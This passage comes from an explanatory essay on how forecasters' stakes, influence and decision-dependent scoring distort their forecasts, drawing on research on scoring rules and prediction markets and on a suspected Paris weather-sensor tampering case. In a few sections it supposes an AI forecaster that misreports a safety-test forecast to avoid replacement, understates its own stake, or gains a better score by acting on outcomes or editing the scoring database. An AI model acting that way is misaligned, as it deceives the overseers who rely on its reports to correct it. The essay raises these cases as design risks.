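Blanco and colleagues then ran a second game in which the opportunity to hedge was obvious. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if their choices differed, with 16 units for X and 14 for Y. Each player also guessed the other's choice and could earn up to 15 units for a confident, correct guess. If both tasks were paid, a player who chose X and confidently guessed that the other would also choose X was sure of at least 15 units. When both tasks were paid, 32.5% of players made a confident guess that matched their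 own choice, compared with 16.2% when only one was paid.

That difference was of borderline statistical significance, with 40 players in one group and 74 in the other. The questionnaires gave clearer evidence. Fifteen of the 40 described the hedging opportunity, compared with 2 of the 74. Some of the 15 explained that they chose Y because they expected others to hedge by choosing X, so the payments changed the behavior even of people who did not hedge.

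Paying for one task at random works because the experimenter controls both payments, whereas the homeowner's client has no control over the flood loss. Armantier and Treich discuss paying people in tickets for a prize, which in theory makes them act as if they were risk-neutral, but this works only if the stake is in tickets too. Armantier and Treich expect stakes outside the laboratory to be much larger than the payments for forecasts, and usually hidden from whoever asks for the forecast.

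Some forecasting systems themselves give forecasters a stake in the outcome. Under a market scoring rule, which several companies use to run prediction markets, forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast. Each receives a score for the new forecast and pays the previous forecaster a score for the old one. Armantier and Treich note that every new forecaster therefore has a stake in the event, because the payment to the previous forecaster depends on the outcome.

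### A stake combined with a little influence

A risk-neutral forecaster has no use for insurance, but it will misreport if its forecast can move an event in which it has a stake. In the earlier example of a company that is trying to raise money, a forecast of p makes the chance of success q = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6), where α is the forecaster's influence. With a stake of v points in the company's success, the forecaster expects a total of

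−q(1 − q) − (p − q)² + vq.

Multiplied out, this is −q + 2pq − p² + vq. If the report p rises by a small amount, q rises by α times that amount. Setting the derivative to zero therefore gives 2(p − q) = α(v + 2p − 1), or

p − q = α(v + 2p − 1)/2.

This is how far the best report exceeds the true probability, as long as α is below 1/2 and the best report lies between 0 and 100%. The 2p − 1 in the brackets comes from the reward for making the event more predictable, which exists even without a stake. That term is at most 1, whereas v has no upper limit.

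With an influence of α = 0.05, raising the forecast by 20 percentage points raises the chance of success by only one point. The best report nevertheless changes a great deal with the stake:

| Stake v, in points | Best report | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 32.8% | 58.6% |
| 0 | 60.6% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 61.4% |
| 15 | 100% | 62.0% |

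Without a stake, the forecaster overstates the chance by about half a percentage point, which few readers would notice. With a stake of 10, it reports 88.3% for an event that happens 61.4% of the time. The extra 1.4 percentage points of probability add 0.14 to its expected payoff, while the forecast's inaccuracy subtracts only 0.07. A stake of −10 makes the forecast equally misleading in the other direction.

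Small influence therefore keeps the error small only if the stake is small too. The error can't exceed α(|v| + 1)/2, but this limit is too loose to be useful when v is large. If α is only 0.01 and the stake is 100 points, the forecaster does best by reporting 100%, although the company then has only a 60.4% chance of succeeding. On questions about wars, elections or epidemics, a single forecast may have very little influence, but a forecaster that cares about the outcome at all could easily care about it a hundred times as much as about its score.

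This distortion would show up in a track record, unlike the strong steering in the previous section. If the forecaster had the same stake in many companies, a reader could see that forecasts of 88% came true only 61% of the time. The mismatch would be much harder to find if the stake varied from question to question, pushing some forecasts up and others down.

For a strictly proper rule other than the Brier score, the stake is added to the slope of the curve G, which changes the earlier formula for the error to

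p − f(p) = f′(p) × (g(p) + v)/g′(p).

The designer can reduce this distortion by scaling up the scores. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, a stake of 10 points matters only as much as a stake of 0.1 points did before. In the company example, the forecaster's best report falls from 88.3% to 60.8%. The designer needs a rough idea of how large the stake is, and the forecaster still earns a higher expected score when the outcome is more predictable.

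Larger payments, as a countermeasure, can also backfire with people. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten for participants without a bonus, their reports moved further toward 50%, apparently because the larger payments made them more cautious. Participants who received a fixed fee gave less biased but noisier forecasts.

A reader who knows only that a forecaster has a stake can't tell which way to correct the forecast. A risk-averse shareholder with no influence understates the company's chances, while a risk-neutral one with some influence overstates them. A risk-averse shareholder with some influence could do either.

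### Paying an expert who cares about the decision

A forecaster can gain from a misreport without changing the event if someone uses the forecast to make a decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a private banquet hall for a civic ceremony. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will rent the hall if that chance is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

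Suppose the mayor's threshold is 50% and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40%. Reporting just over 50% lowers his expected Brier score by (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01. Any kickback worth more than 0.01 points to him is therefore enough to make him misreport, even though the location of the ceremony doesn't affect the weather. A kickback worth 0.04 points would lead him to report just over 50% whenever he believes the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%.

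Boutilier proposes deducting the expert's benefit from the payment. If the mayor rents the hall, she pays the forecaster his score minus the value of the kickback. With the kickback, his total is then just his score, so an honest report is again his best choice. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision taken. A mayor who ignores the kickback therefore can't make up for it by choosing a different scoring rule.

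The mayor doesn't have to announce her threshold in advance, because she can make the deduction after the decision. Secrecy alone would weaken the forecaster's incentive to misreport, since he wouldn't know how far to exaggerate, but it wouldn't remove it.

An expert who expects to lose money from the deduction may refuse to give a forecast. To ensure that he never does better by refusing, the decision maker must guarantee him at least as much as he would get from his favorite decision. In the worst case, this guarantee costs her as much as the largest difference that her choice can make to him. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to pick experts who share similar interests with them, who have little stake in the decision, or who cannot refuse to take part. This cost matters less for an AI, because its developer can require it to make forecasts.

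The decision maker must also know what each decision is worth to the expert, which is the harder requirement. Boutilier showed that if she knows each value to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ from misreporting. The limit falls to δ if she estimates all the values in the same way, for example by always taking the middle of the range.

A forecaster who can gain only a little by misreporting may still misreport by a lot. Under the Brier score, misreporting a probability by d lowers his expected score by only d², so a possible gain of δ can make misreports of up to √δ worthwhile. If the mayor knows the forecaster's benefits to within 0.01 points, the forecaster may still misreport by 10 percentage points. To keep his misreport below one percentage point, she would have to know his benefits to within 0.0001 points.

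Boutilier argues that such misreports do limited damage to the decision. The expert gains only if the decision changes, and a limited misreport can change it only when the honest forecast is close to the threshold. Near the threshold, the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall, so she loses little by choosing the wrong one. She can reduce the loss further by using a scoring rule that is more strongly curved near the thresholds that matter most. But this argument covers only the mayor's decision. A farmer who reads the same forecast and has a different threshold could lose a lot from an error of 10 points.

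### What would count as a stake for an AI?

A developer who wanted to apply Boutilier's deduction to an AI would have to know what the AI gains from each event or decision, in the same units as its score. An employer can ask a human expert to disclose shares, fees and family ties. An AI has none of these, but other things could distort its forecasts in the same way.

Reward from other tasks is the easiest case to deal with. Suppose a developer trains one system to forecast a share price and to trade the share, and adds the two rewards together. Its trades then give the system a stake in the price. The developer wrote the reward formula, so she can calculate the stake and deduct it, or keep the two rewards apart. If the system maximizes its expected total reward, a point of reward is worth the same to it in every outcome, so it would have no reason to use its forecasts as insurance. Its stake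 would matter only to the extent that its forecasts moved the price or affected its trades.

Training might also give a system goals that the developer did not specify. For example, a system that learned from users' approval might come to care whether their projects succeed. If its forecasts affected whether investors funded those projects, it would be in the same position as the forecaster in the table above, except that v would not appear in the reward formula. The system also might not be risk-neutral about such a goal, in which case it might distort its forecasts even where it had no influence.

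A system's own deployment could also be a stake. Suppose a developer asks a model how likely its successor is to fail a safety test, and will keep the current model in service if the answer is above 30%. If the current model places any value on staying in service, it has the same incentive as the weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. A model that believes the chance is 25% would worsen its expected Brier score by only about 0.0025 points by reporting just over 30%.

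The developer could ask the model how much it values staying in service and deduct that amount. But the model would gain by understating that value, because a smaller deduction would leave it with more of the benefit. To set the deduction correctly, she would need evidence about the model's goals that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

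## What if the forecaster can act to make its forecast come true?

The weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall can affect where the mayor holds her ceremony, but not whether it rains. Many other forecasters can change the event they forecast. An engineer who forecasts whether a product will ship on time can work late to finish it, or delay it.

The engineer acts on the product directly, not through readers, so keeping the forecast secret doesn't remove this kind of influence. He also doesn't have to give up accuracy, because he can act first and then report the new probability honestly. In the funding example, the forecaster could raise the company's chances only by publishing a number that was too high, and the score penalized the error.

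### How much an action is worth

Suppose a product has a 50% chance of shipping on time. An engineer who honestly reports 50% expects a Brier score of −0.25. If he works through the weekends, raises the chance to 90% and reports 90%, he expects −0.09. If he instead hides a key component, lowers the chance to 10% and reports 10%, he also expects −0.09. Either plan gains him 0.16 points, so it is worth carrying out if he values those points more than the effort it takes. The score doesn't depend on which outcome is better for anyone, so he will choose the plan that takes less effort, which is often sabotage.

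*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit designing an AI that only makes predictions, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result accurately. He predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. If Brazil had a 60% chance of winning, an honest player would expect a score of −0.24. His best efforts might raise that chance by a few points, but if he could lower it to 5% by playing badly, his expected score would rise to about −0.05.

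An action is worthwhile to the forecaster only if it changes the event's probability enough. If success is 70% likely, the forecaster gains nothing from sabotage unless it pushes that probability below 30%, because a 30% event is as hard to predict as a 70% event.

When a forecaster plans the report and the action together, their order doesn't affect the score, but it does if the opportunity to act comes as a surprise after the report. An engineer who has reported a 50% chance that the product will ship on time will score −0.25 whether or not it does, so he has no reason to interfere. If he has honestly reported 70%, he can raise his expected score by 0.12 by making success certain.

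Multiplying every score by 100 reduced the distortion from an outside stake, but it makes the problem worse here. The gain rises from 0.16 to 16, while hiding the component is no harder than before. A track record wouldn't expose the engineer either. The products he gives a 10% chance of shipping on time do so 10% of the time, and his average score is better than that of a colleague who leaves the products alone.

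### Why markets pay most for surprises

Under a market scoring rule, a forecaster earns its own score minus the previous forecaster's. Suppose the rule uses the Brier score and the previous forecast is r. A new forecaster that honestly reports the true probability q has an expected payoff of (q − r)², which is zero if q equals r and grows as q moves away from r in either direction.

If the market gives the product a 90% chance of success, an engineer who makes success certain expects to earn 0.01 points, while one who makes failure certain expects to earn 0.81. The more likely a project seems to succeed, the more a saboteur can earn from it. The same is true of ordinary betting, where a bet on an event with a market probability of 1% pays about 99 to 1.

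In April 2026, somebody may have exploited this in Paris. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, settled bets on the city's daily high temperature using a single sensor near a runway at Charles de Gaulle airport. ITC.ua's *Самая горячая ставка*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the sensor's reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes at about 9:30 one evening, while the humidity fell sharply. No other weather station in the Paris area recorded anything similar. A trader who had bet about $119 that the day's high would exceed 18°C, which market prices implied was about 1% likely, made a profit of more than $21,000.

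The sensor had also recorded a sudden spike on April 6. CNN, as cited in Newsit's *Γαλλία*, reported winnings of $14,000 for that day and $20,000 for April 15. ITC.ua attributes both wins to the same trader. The national weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police and, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Γαλλία*, mentioned physical evidence on one of the instruments. Traders speculated that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer. Allyn (2026) reported for NPR in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* that the police were still investigating in late April, and Newsit noted that nobody had confirmed the cause.

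If the trader did heat the sensor, a profit of about $34,000 was enough to motivate tampering with an instrument that aircraft depend on. Air traffic controllers use the temperature data to plan routes and space planes apart, according to The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike*.

Heating a sensor changes the recorded temperature but not the weather. The payment depends only on the record, so that is all a bettor needs to change. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, which removed the incentive to tamper with the old sensor but created one to tamper with the new one. Settling bets on the median of several stations would make tampering harder.

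In July 2026, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). Weather betting has continued to grow elsewhere. In August, its rival Kalshi announced that it would verify some outcomes with data from The Weather Company, and said trading in its climate and weather markets was on course for $1.1 billion a year. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, describes the weather as something humans have very little control over. That is true, but the Paris case suggests that people can sometimes influence a thermometer's reading.

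Larger sums have gone to people suspected of knowing an outcome in advance. A CNN investigation in March 2026 found evidence that one trader had won almost $1 million on Polymarket over two years by correctly predicting American and Israeli military action against Iran. The trader is suspected of having inside information, not of influencing the attacks. But an official who could affect the date of an attack would have both inside information and influence, and no one could tell from the betting record alone which one the official had used.

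### When employees bet on their own projects

Companies including Hewlett-Packard, Yahoo and Google have run prediction markets for their staff. In such a market, people on both sides of a bet may be able to influence the result. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models this situation and finds that their efforts usually cancel out only in part.

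In the model, employees trade shares that pay one unit of money if a project meets its deadline. They start with different opinions about its chances and have private information. Each employee can push the project's log-odds of success up or down, at a personal cost that rises more and more steeply with the size of the push. Employees who have placed a bet always push in the direction that favors it.

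Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that an employee's aversion to risk, A, doesn't depend on wealth. Their condition for the best amount of effort then simplifies to

marginal cost of effort = (π − p)/A,

where π is the employee's own probability of success and p is the market price. A negative value means effort against the project. Employees therefore try harder the more they disagree with the market.

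For example, suppose the price is 30% and there are two equally risk-averse employees, an optimist who puts the chance of success at 45% and a pessimist who puts it at 18%. The optimist is 15 points from the price and the pessimist is 12, so the optimist works a little harder and the project's chances rise on balance. Most of the effort is wasted because the employees are working against each other. If the price were 70% instead, the pessimist would work harder. A push of a given size in log-odds changes a probability near 50% the most, so the employee whose belief is closer to 50% expects the same effort to change the probability more.

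The proof for two such employees shows that their combined effort moves the project's probability toward 50%, but never past it. A lone forecaster scored by the Brier rule instead has an incentive to move the event's probability away from 50%. So whether manipulation makes a project more or less predictable depends on the payment scheme.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's model assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which they concede may be unrealistic, and they leave measuring how much manipulation occurs to later work. *Trading on a Rigged Game* models people who can affect the outcome but may never trade. When some of them are unlikely to trade, prices still reveal the outcome that the traders' private information implies. If they are all likely to trade, an early trader may earn more by choosing a price that lets a later trader share the profit, and the two can then bring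 about the outcome together.

### Scoring rules that never reward harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) asked in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* whether a payment scheme could avoid these incentives altogether. Their examples are a market on terrorist attacks, which may give someone a reason to carry one out, and a company's market on a product release, which may reward sabotage. They call a scheme principal-aligned if it never gives a forecaster a reason to harm the principal, the person who pays for the forecasts. They characterized all the proper scoring rules with this property.

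For an event with two outcomes, the curve G from the theorem on convex curves shows whether the condition holds. An honest forecaster expects a score of G(q) when the chance of success is q, and so gains by lowering that chance wherever G slopes downward. If the principal wants success, G must never fall as q rises. The Brier curve q² − q falls as q rises from 0 to 50%. Adding one point for success turns the curve into q², which never falls, and no smaller bonus is enough.

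With this bonus, the engineer's expected score falls from 0.25 to 0.01 if he lowers the chance of success from 50% to 10%, and rises to 0.81 if he raises the chance to 90%. The rule is still strictly proper, so he reports the probability honestly in every case.

The principal has to know which outcome she prefers and, when there are more than two, how much she values each. Suppose a product can ship early, ship late or never ship, and she values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0. She therefore values a guaranteed late release as much as a 50% chance of an early release and a 50% chance of none. If the forecaster expected a higher score in one of these two situations, he would be willing to bring it about even if that left her slightly worse off. A principal-aligned rule must therefore give both situations the same expected score.

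That requirement makes the forecasts less informative. The best expected score can depend only on the principal's expected value, which is 5 in both situations. A forecaster who is sure of a late release gets the same expected score by reporting an even chance of the other two outcomes as by reporting truthfully, so the rule is proper but no longer strictly proper. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a similar result for experts who recommend an action and predict its outcome. They also found that a scheme for several experts generally must not let any of them profit when the principal's project fails, as they could by betting against it in an ordinary prediction market.

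Alignment also costs more as the number of forecasters grows. A market scoring rule is cheap because each forecaster pays the one before, so the principal covers only the difference between the last score and the first. If the market starts at 50% and uses the Brier score, the principal never pays more than 0.25 points in total. But a forecaster's expected payoff, (q − r)², falls as q rises toward the previous forecast r, so the forecaster can gain by sabotaging the project. Removing this incentive takes a bonus of 2r points for success. If ten forecasters each start from a forecast of 50%, the principal owes them ten bonus points in total when the project succeeds.

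Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) proved that, in the worst case, the cost of an aligned scheme for n forecasters is roughly proportional to n times the cost of an unaligned one. Comparing costs makes sense only if the schemes give forecasters a similar incentive to be informative. In an erratum to the paper, they measure this incentive by what a forecaster can lose by always giving the same "dummy" report. A rule provides incentive c if, for every dummy report, there is some belief under which honest reporting earns at least c more. The Brier score provides an incentive of 0.25, because a forecaster who always says 50% loses that much when certain of the outcome.

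The curve of a strictly proper rule is never flat, so a principal can choose only which direction to reward. The bonus that deters sabotage also increases the reward for raising the chance of success. For an increase from 50% to 90%, the reward grows from 0.16 to 0.56 points. The engineer might earn it by skipping the safety tests. The rule protects the principal against a late release but not a dangerous one, because the formula covers only whether the product ships.

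### A forecaster with tools

An AI that only outputs probabilities can influence events only through the people and programs that read them. An AI agent that can run code, send messages or spend money can act on events directly, as the engineer can. Sabotage takes the engineer time, and he might lose his job over it. An AI agent trained on its forecasting score is deterred only by the penalties its developer has included in the reward. If the developer has included no penalties, an agent that maximizes its reward will act whenever doing so increases that reward, even slightly.

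Such an agent might forecast thousands of questions and look for the few whose outcomes it can determine with little effort. It could easily control whether a web page changes by Friday, but it could hardly start or prevent a war. The record of an outcome may be easier to change than the outcome itself, as in Paris. An agent that could edit the database used to score its forecasts could get a perfect score on a question about a war without affecting the war. AI agents have already tampered with the code that scored them in programming tasks, though those tasks did not involve forecasting.

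Competition could give AI forecasters another motive to influence outcomes. In a LessWrong discussion titled *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a commenter pointed out that a predictor able to act would have an incentive to change the world so that its forecasts were more accurate than its rivals'. If a forecaster earns its Brier score minus that of a rival that reports r, its expected advantage is (q − r)², as in the market, so it gains most by bringing about the outcome its rival considers least likely.

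The cost of principal-aligned payments matters little for an AI, because a developer can hand out reward points for free. But the developer would have to decide which outcome she prefers for every question, and the bonus would give the AI a stake in that outcome. As in the funding example, that stake makes the forecast less honest if the forecast itself also influences the outcome.

Taking away the forecaster's tools is simpler and doesn't require the developer to rank outcomes. But it would not be enough if a second copy of the model still had tools and the developer rewarded both copies for the forecast's accuracy.

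## What if the forecast decides which action is taken?

A forecaster without tools can still influence events through its readers, but a reader may be able to remove this influence by asking for conditional forecasts, one for each possible action. For example, a health minister can ask how likely a large wave of Covid-19 is if she imposes social distancing and how likely it is if she doesn't, instead of asking only how likely it is overall.

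Some well-known forecasts already have this form. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts average global temperatures under various scenarios for air pollution.

### Why separate forecasts can be correct

In the earlier version of the Covid example, no single forecast could be correct, because the response to each one made it false. With conditional forecasts, the forecaster can report a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The minister compares the two and imposes distancing. Both forecasts are correct regardless of her decision.

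The forecasts affect the minister's decision, but they have no further effect on the virus once she has made it. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance. In symbols, it requires

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the action, and do(F) means that the forecaster issues the forecast F. Given the action, the outcome's probability must be the same whatever the forecaster reports.

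Suppose we know which variables affect which, but not how strongly or in what direction. Boeken and colleagues proved that we can then be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if the causal diagram guarantees forecast-invariance. For that guarantee, every path from the forecast to the outcome must go through the action, and no hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome.

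A forecast that reaches the public would break the first requirement. If it frightens citizens into staying at home whatever the minister decides, it affects the virus through their behavior as well as through her decision. The minister could ask for a separate forecast for each combination of her decision and the citizens' behavior, but the number of forecasts grows quickly as she adds conditions.

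A factor hidden from the forecaster can leave it with no correct forecast, even if the forecast affects nothing except the decision. Suppose an operation succeeds for 80% of strong patients and 40% of weak ones, half of all patients are strong, and the surgeon can tell them apart but the forecaster can't. The surgeon operates on everyone if the forecast chance of success is above 70%, and otherwise only on the strong patients. Any forecast above 70% therefore produces a success rate of 60%, and any other forecast produces one of 80%, so no forecast matches the success rate it produces.

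Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention a 2021 study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that instead kept to short time horizons, so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the outcome. This approach doesn't help a minister decide whether to introduce such measures.

### A lie that nobody tests

Even when the condition holds, a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Suppose a company can launch only one of two products, A with a 50% chance of success or B with a 25% chance. The company asks for a forecast for each product, launches the one with the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster the Brier score of that forecast.

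If the forecaster is honest, the company launches A and the forecaster expects a score of −0.25. If it reports 20% for A and an honest 25% for B, the company launches B. The forecaster then expects 0.25 × (−0.75²) + 0.75 × (−0.25²), or about −0.19. Lying improves the forecaster's expected score but halves the company's chance of success.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) introduced the example with the logarithmic score, and Boeken and colleagues adapted it to the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the same lie raises the expected score from −0.69 to −0.56.

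In the funding example, the forecaster had to accept some inaccuracy in return for its influence. Here, lying about A doesn't lower its score, because the company never launches A and so never learns how accurate that forecast was. The forecast for B is accurate. A forecaster that did this many times would have a perfect calibration record on the products the company launched.

Under the Brier score, the forecaster wants the company to choose whichever product has a chance of success furthest from 50%:

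| Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B | Score if the company launches A | Score if it launches B | Product the forecaster prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | −0.09 | −0.21 | A |
| 60% | 30% | −0.24 | −0.21 | B |
| 50% | 25% | −0.25 | −0.19 | B |
| 30% | 5% | −0.21 | −0.05 | B |

If every option is more likely to succeed than to fail, the best option is also the easiest to predict, so the forecaster has no reason to mislead the company. If every option will probably fail, the worst one is the easiest to predict, so the forecaster scores best when the company chooses it. This incentive would therefore be most dangerous to someone whose options are all unlikely to succeed, such as experimental treatments for a usually fatal disease.

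Markets have this problem too. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of each possible action. A decision maker uses the final forecasts to choose an action, and the market cancels all bets on the others. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues show how a trader could profit from misleading such a market.

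In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher chance of making a profit according to the market forecast. That chance is two-thirds for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If he says so, the company invests in wind, and he earns nothing because only the wind forecast is scored and he hasn't improved it. If he corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar. Under the Brier score, he then expects to earn (1/3 − 2/3)², or about 0.11 points, for correcting the solar forecast.

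### What no scoring rule can do

Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring formula, including the Brier score, can make honesty about every action the single best policy if the company's decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same forecasts always lead to the same action.

To see why, imagine two forecasters who both believe that B has a 25% chance of success. One believes that A has a 10% chance, and the other believes 20%. For honesty to be strictly best, the first must expect a higher score from saying 10% about A than from saying 20%, and the second must expect the opposite. But the company launches B after either report, and the forecasters agree about B, so they must also agree on the expected score of each report. They therefore can't rank the two reports differently.

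A decision maker might accept careless forecasts about the actions she rejects, provided that she chooses the best action, gets an honest forecast for it, and gives the forecaster nothing to gain by lying about the rest. Othman and Sandholm called a scoring rule with these properties quasi-strictly proper. According to Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, they proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when a decision maker with a single forecaster always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" doesn't change the score.

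For two outcomes, this follows from the convex curve G, which gives an honest forecaster's expected score for each probability of success. If the scoring rule is symmetric and strictly proper, G is symmetric and strictly convex, so its lowest point is at 50%. A forecaster whose best option has a 50% chance of success will therefore prefer any worse option. It can get the worse option chosen by understating the best option's chance of success, and nobody will test that forecast because the best option is not taken.

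Hudson explains that a designer would want a symmetric rule because an asymmetric one requires saying which outcomes are better, and people find it hard to specify their values. The result also depends on having only one forecaster, and Hudson shows that competition between two or more can overcome it.

Boeken and colleagues proved a further impossibility result. No ordinary scoring rule, applied to the forecast for the chosen action, can guarantee that correct forecasts are optimal for every way the decision maker might respond to them, so even the forecast for the chosen action can be wrong. The result doesn't assume that she takes the action with the best forecast.

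Suppose an established project has a 50% chance of success and a new one has a 90% chance. The company's board dismisses any forecast above 80% as salesmanship and then chooses the established project. Honest forecasts therefore give the forecaster an expected score of −0.25. If it instead reports 80% for the new project, the board chooses that project, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.09 − (0.9 − 0.8)², or −0.10. It will therefore understate the new project's chance of success, even though it will be scored on that project.

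The general proof uses the same construction, in which one action has a predictable outcome, the other has an unpredictable one, and the decision maker takes the predictable action only after one particular incorrect forecast. The proof works for any scoring rule that gives a slightly wrong forecast of the predictable outcome a worse score than a correct one, but a better score than a correct forecast of the unpredictable outcome. The Brier and logarithmic scores both do this.

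The theorem holds even if the decision maker always gives every action some chance of being chosen. In the example, suppose the board follows its usual practice 90% of the time and chooses the other project 10% of the time. An honest forecaster then expects a score of about −0.23, while one that reports 80% expects about −0.12. The proof relies on a decision maker who reacts strangely, as this board does, so it does not settle whether some rule works when the decision maker's behavior is known and sensible.

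### Trying every action some of the time

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, proposed a remedy that combines randomization with a change to the score. The decision maker gives every action a positive probability, chooses at random according to those probabilities, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action she took. In the later paper, Chen and colleagues write this as

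score = S(forecast for the chosen action, outcome) / (probability of choosing that action),

where S is any strictly proper scoring rule. When the forecaster works out its expected score, it multiplies each action's score by the probability of that action, and the division cancels the multiplication. It therefore expects the sum of its ordinary scores for all the actions, as if the company were certain to launch every product. Changing the company's choice no longer affects this sum.

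If the company launches the product with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, an honest forecaster expects −0.25 for A plus −0.1875 for B, a total of −0.4375. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A, the company will usually launch B, but the forecaster's expected total falls by (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09. The remedy also works with the suspicious board, where reporting 80% for the new project lowers the expected total from −0.34 to −0.35.

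Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and giving more weight to the questions he is less likely to grade.

They also proved that a decision market needs the randomization. With a single forecaster there are exceptions, but only for isolated sets of forecasts. If the decision maker can rule out an action under one forecast, there is a nearby forecast under which she must give every action a nonzero probability.

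This method means she must sometimes do what she believes is wrong. That does little harm to the company, because launching B instead of A 1% of the time lowers its overall chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point. But a hospital that used the method to decide on surgery would have to operate on a few patients whom it expected the operation to kill.

Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker can read the forecasts before she sets the probability of taking each action. She can choose any probabilities above zero, as long as the forecaster believes that she will give every action some chance. But they acknowledge that a promise to risk bad actions may not be credible, and Hudson argues that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. If the forecaster expects the decision maker to back out, it will assume that its forecast for that action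 won't be tested.

She also needs to know the exact probability that she would choose the action she took. A computer that chooses by drawing a random number can record this probability, but a committee that usually follows the forecast and occasionally overrules it doesn't know how likely it was to choose as it did. Boeken and colleagues note that if the probabilities have to be estimated, it is unclear whether any unbiased estimate exists.

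Rare actions make the scores very noisy. If the company takes an action only 1% of the time, the score is multiplied by 100 when it does, so a forecast of 25% before a success scores −56.25 instead of −0.5625. In the example above, an honest forecaster's score has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points per launch, roughly 30 times the 0.09 points that it would lose by lying about A. It would take about 1,000 launches for the random variation in its average score to fall to the size of that loss, and about 10,000 if the company launched the weaker product only 0.1% of the time. Hudson notes that in machine learning, the training data needed grows without limit as the probabilities shrink.

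### Paying the forecaster in results

A company that won't make bad choices on purpose could ask a single expert which action to take, instead of requesting a forecast for every action. Chen and colleagues suggest paying the expert a percentage of the company's profit. The expert then wants that profit to be as high as possible, and the company can follow the recommendation every time.

A fixed percentage doesn't reward the expert for accurately predicting how well the action will turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by selling the expert shares in the result at a rising price. Suppose a share pays one point if the product succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the price per share rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the expert buys up to one whole share. The expert will buy until the price equals the probability he gives to success, so the amount he buys reveals his belief. If he believes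 the product has a 50% chance, he will buy half a share, because beyond that point the price is higher than what a share is worth to him.

If he reports an expected value of m and the result turns out to be y, this arrangement pays him

my − m²/2.

If he reports honestly, he expects 0.125 points for recommending A and about 0.03 for recommending B, so he recommends A. If he recommends A but claims its chance is 80%, he expects only 0.08.

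When the only outcomes are success and failure, this payment is half the sum of the Brier score and a one-point bonus for success. The same bonus removed the engineer's incentive to sabotage his product. Here it makes the forecaster prefer the action with the highest chance of success, even if another action's outcome is more predictable. The impossibility result for symmetric rules doesn't apply, because the bonus distinguishes success from failure.

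With more than two outcomes, the decision maker gets less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if a payment rule always makes it optimal for the expert to recommend the best action, it can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about any other feature of its results, such as the variance or the chance of a particular outcome. In an extreme case, the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under a version of the Brier score with a maximum of 1, an honest expert expects 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one, so the expert does better by recommending the bad one. Any payment for accuracy beyond the expected utility gives some predictable action an advantage unrelated to its expected utility.

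A decision maker may still want the full set of conditional forecasts, for example to make the final choice herself. Boeken and colleagues analyze a version in which she picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts, then pays the forecaster whatever utility she obtains. If forecast-invariance holds, honest forecasts are optimal, but so is any other set of forecasts that leads her to the same action. A forecaster that believes actions A and B have 50% and 25% chances of success would do equally well by reporting 99% and 1%. The decision maker would then choose correctly without learning how likely she was to succeed.

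Hudson raises other objections. The decision maker has to assign a utility to every outcome, which is often difficult. Some outcomes could change what she values, or prevent her from reporting honestly how things turned out. If an AI's reward depends on how satisfied she says she is, it might recommend an action that makes her easier to please. She may also need the probabilities themselves, for instance to prepare for a failure.

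Rewarding an AI oracle according to the decision maker's utility also gives it a stake in what happens, which the oracle proposal was meant to avoid. This stake is harmless if the decision maker has specified her utility correctly and the AI can influence events only through her choice among known actions. If the AI can also influence events in other ways, it has a reason to do so.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

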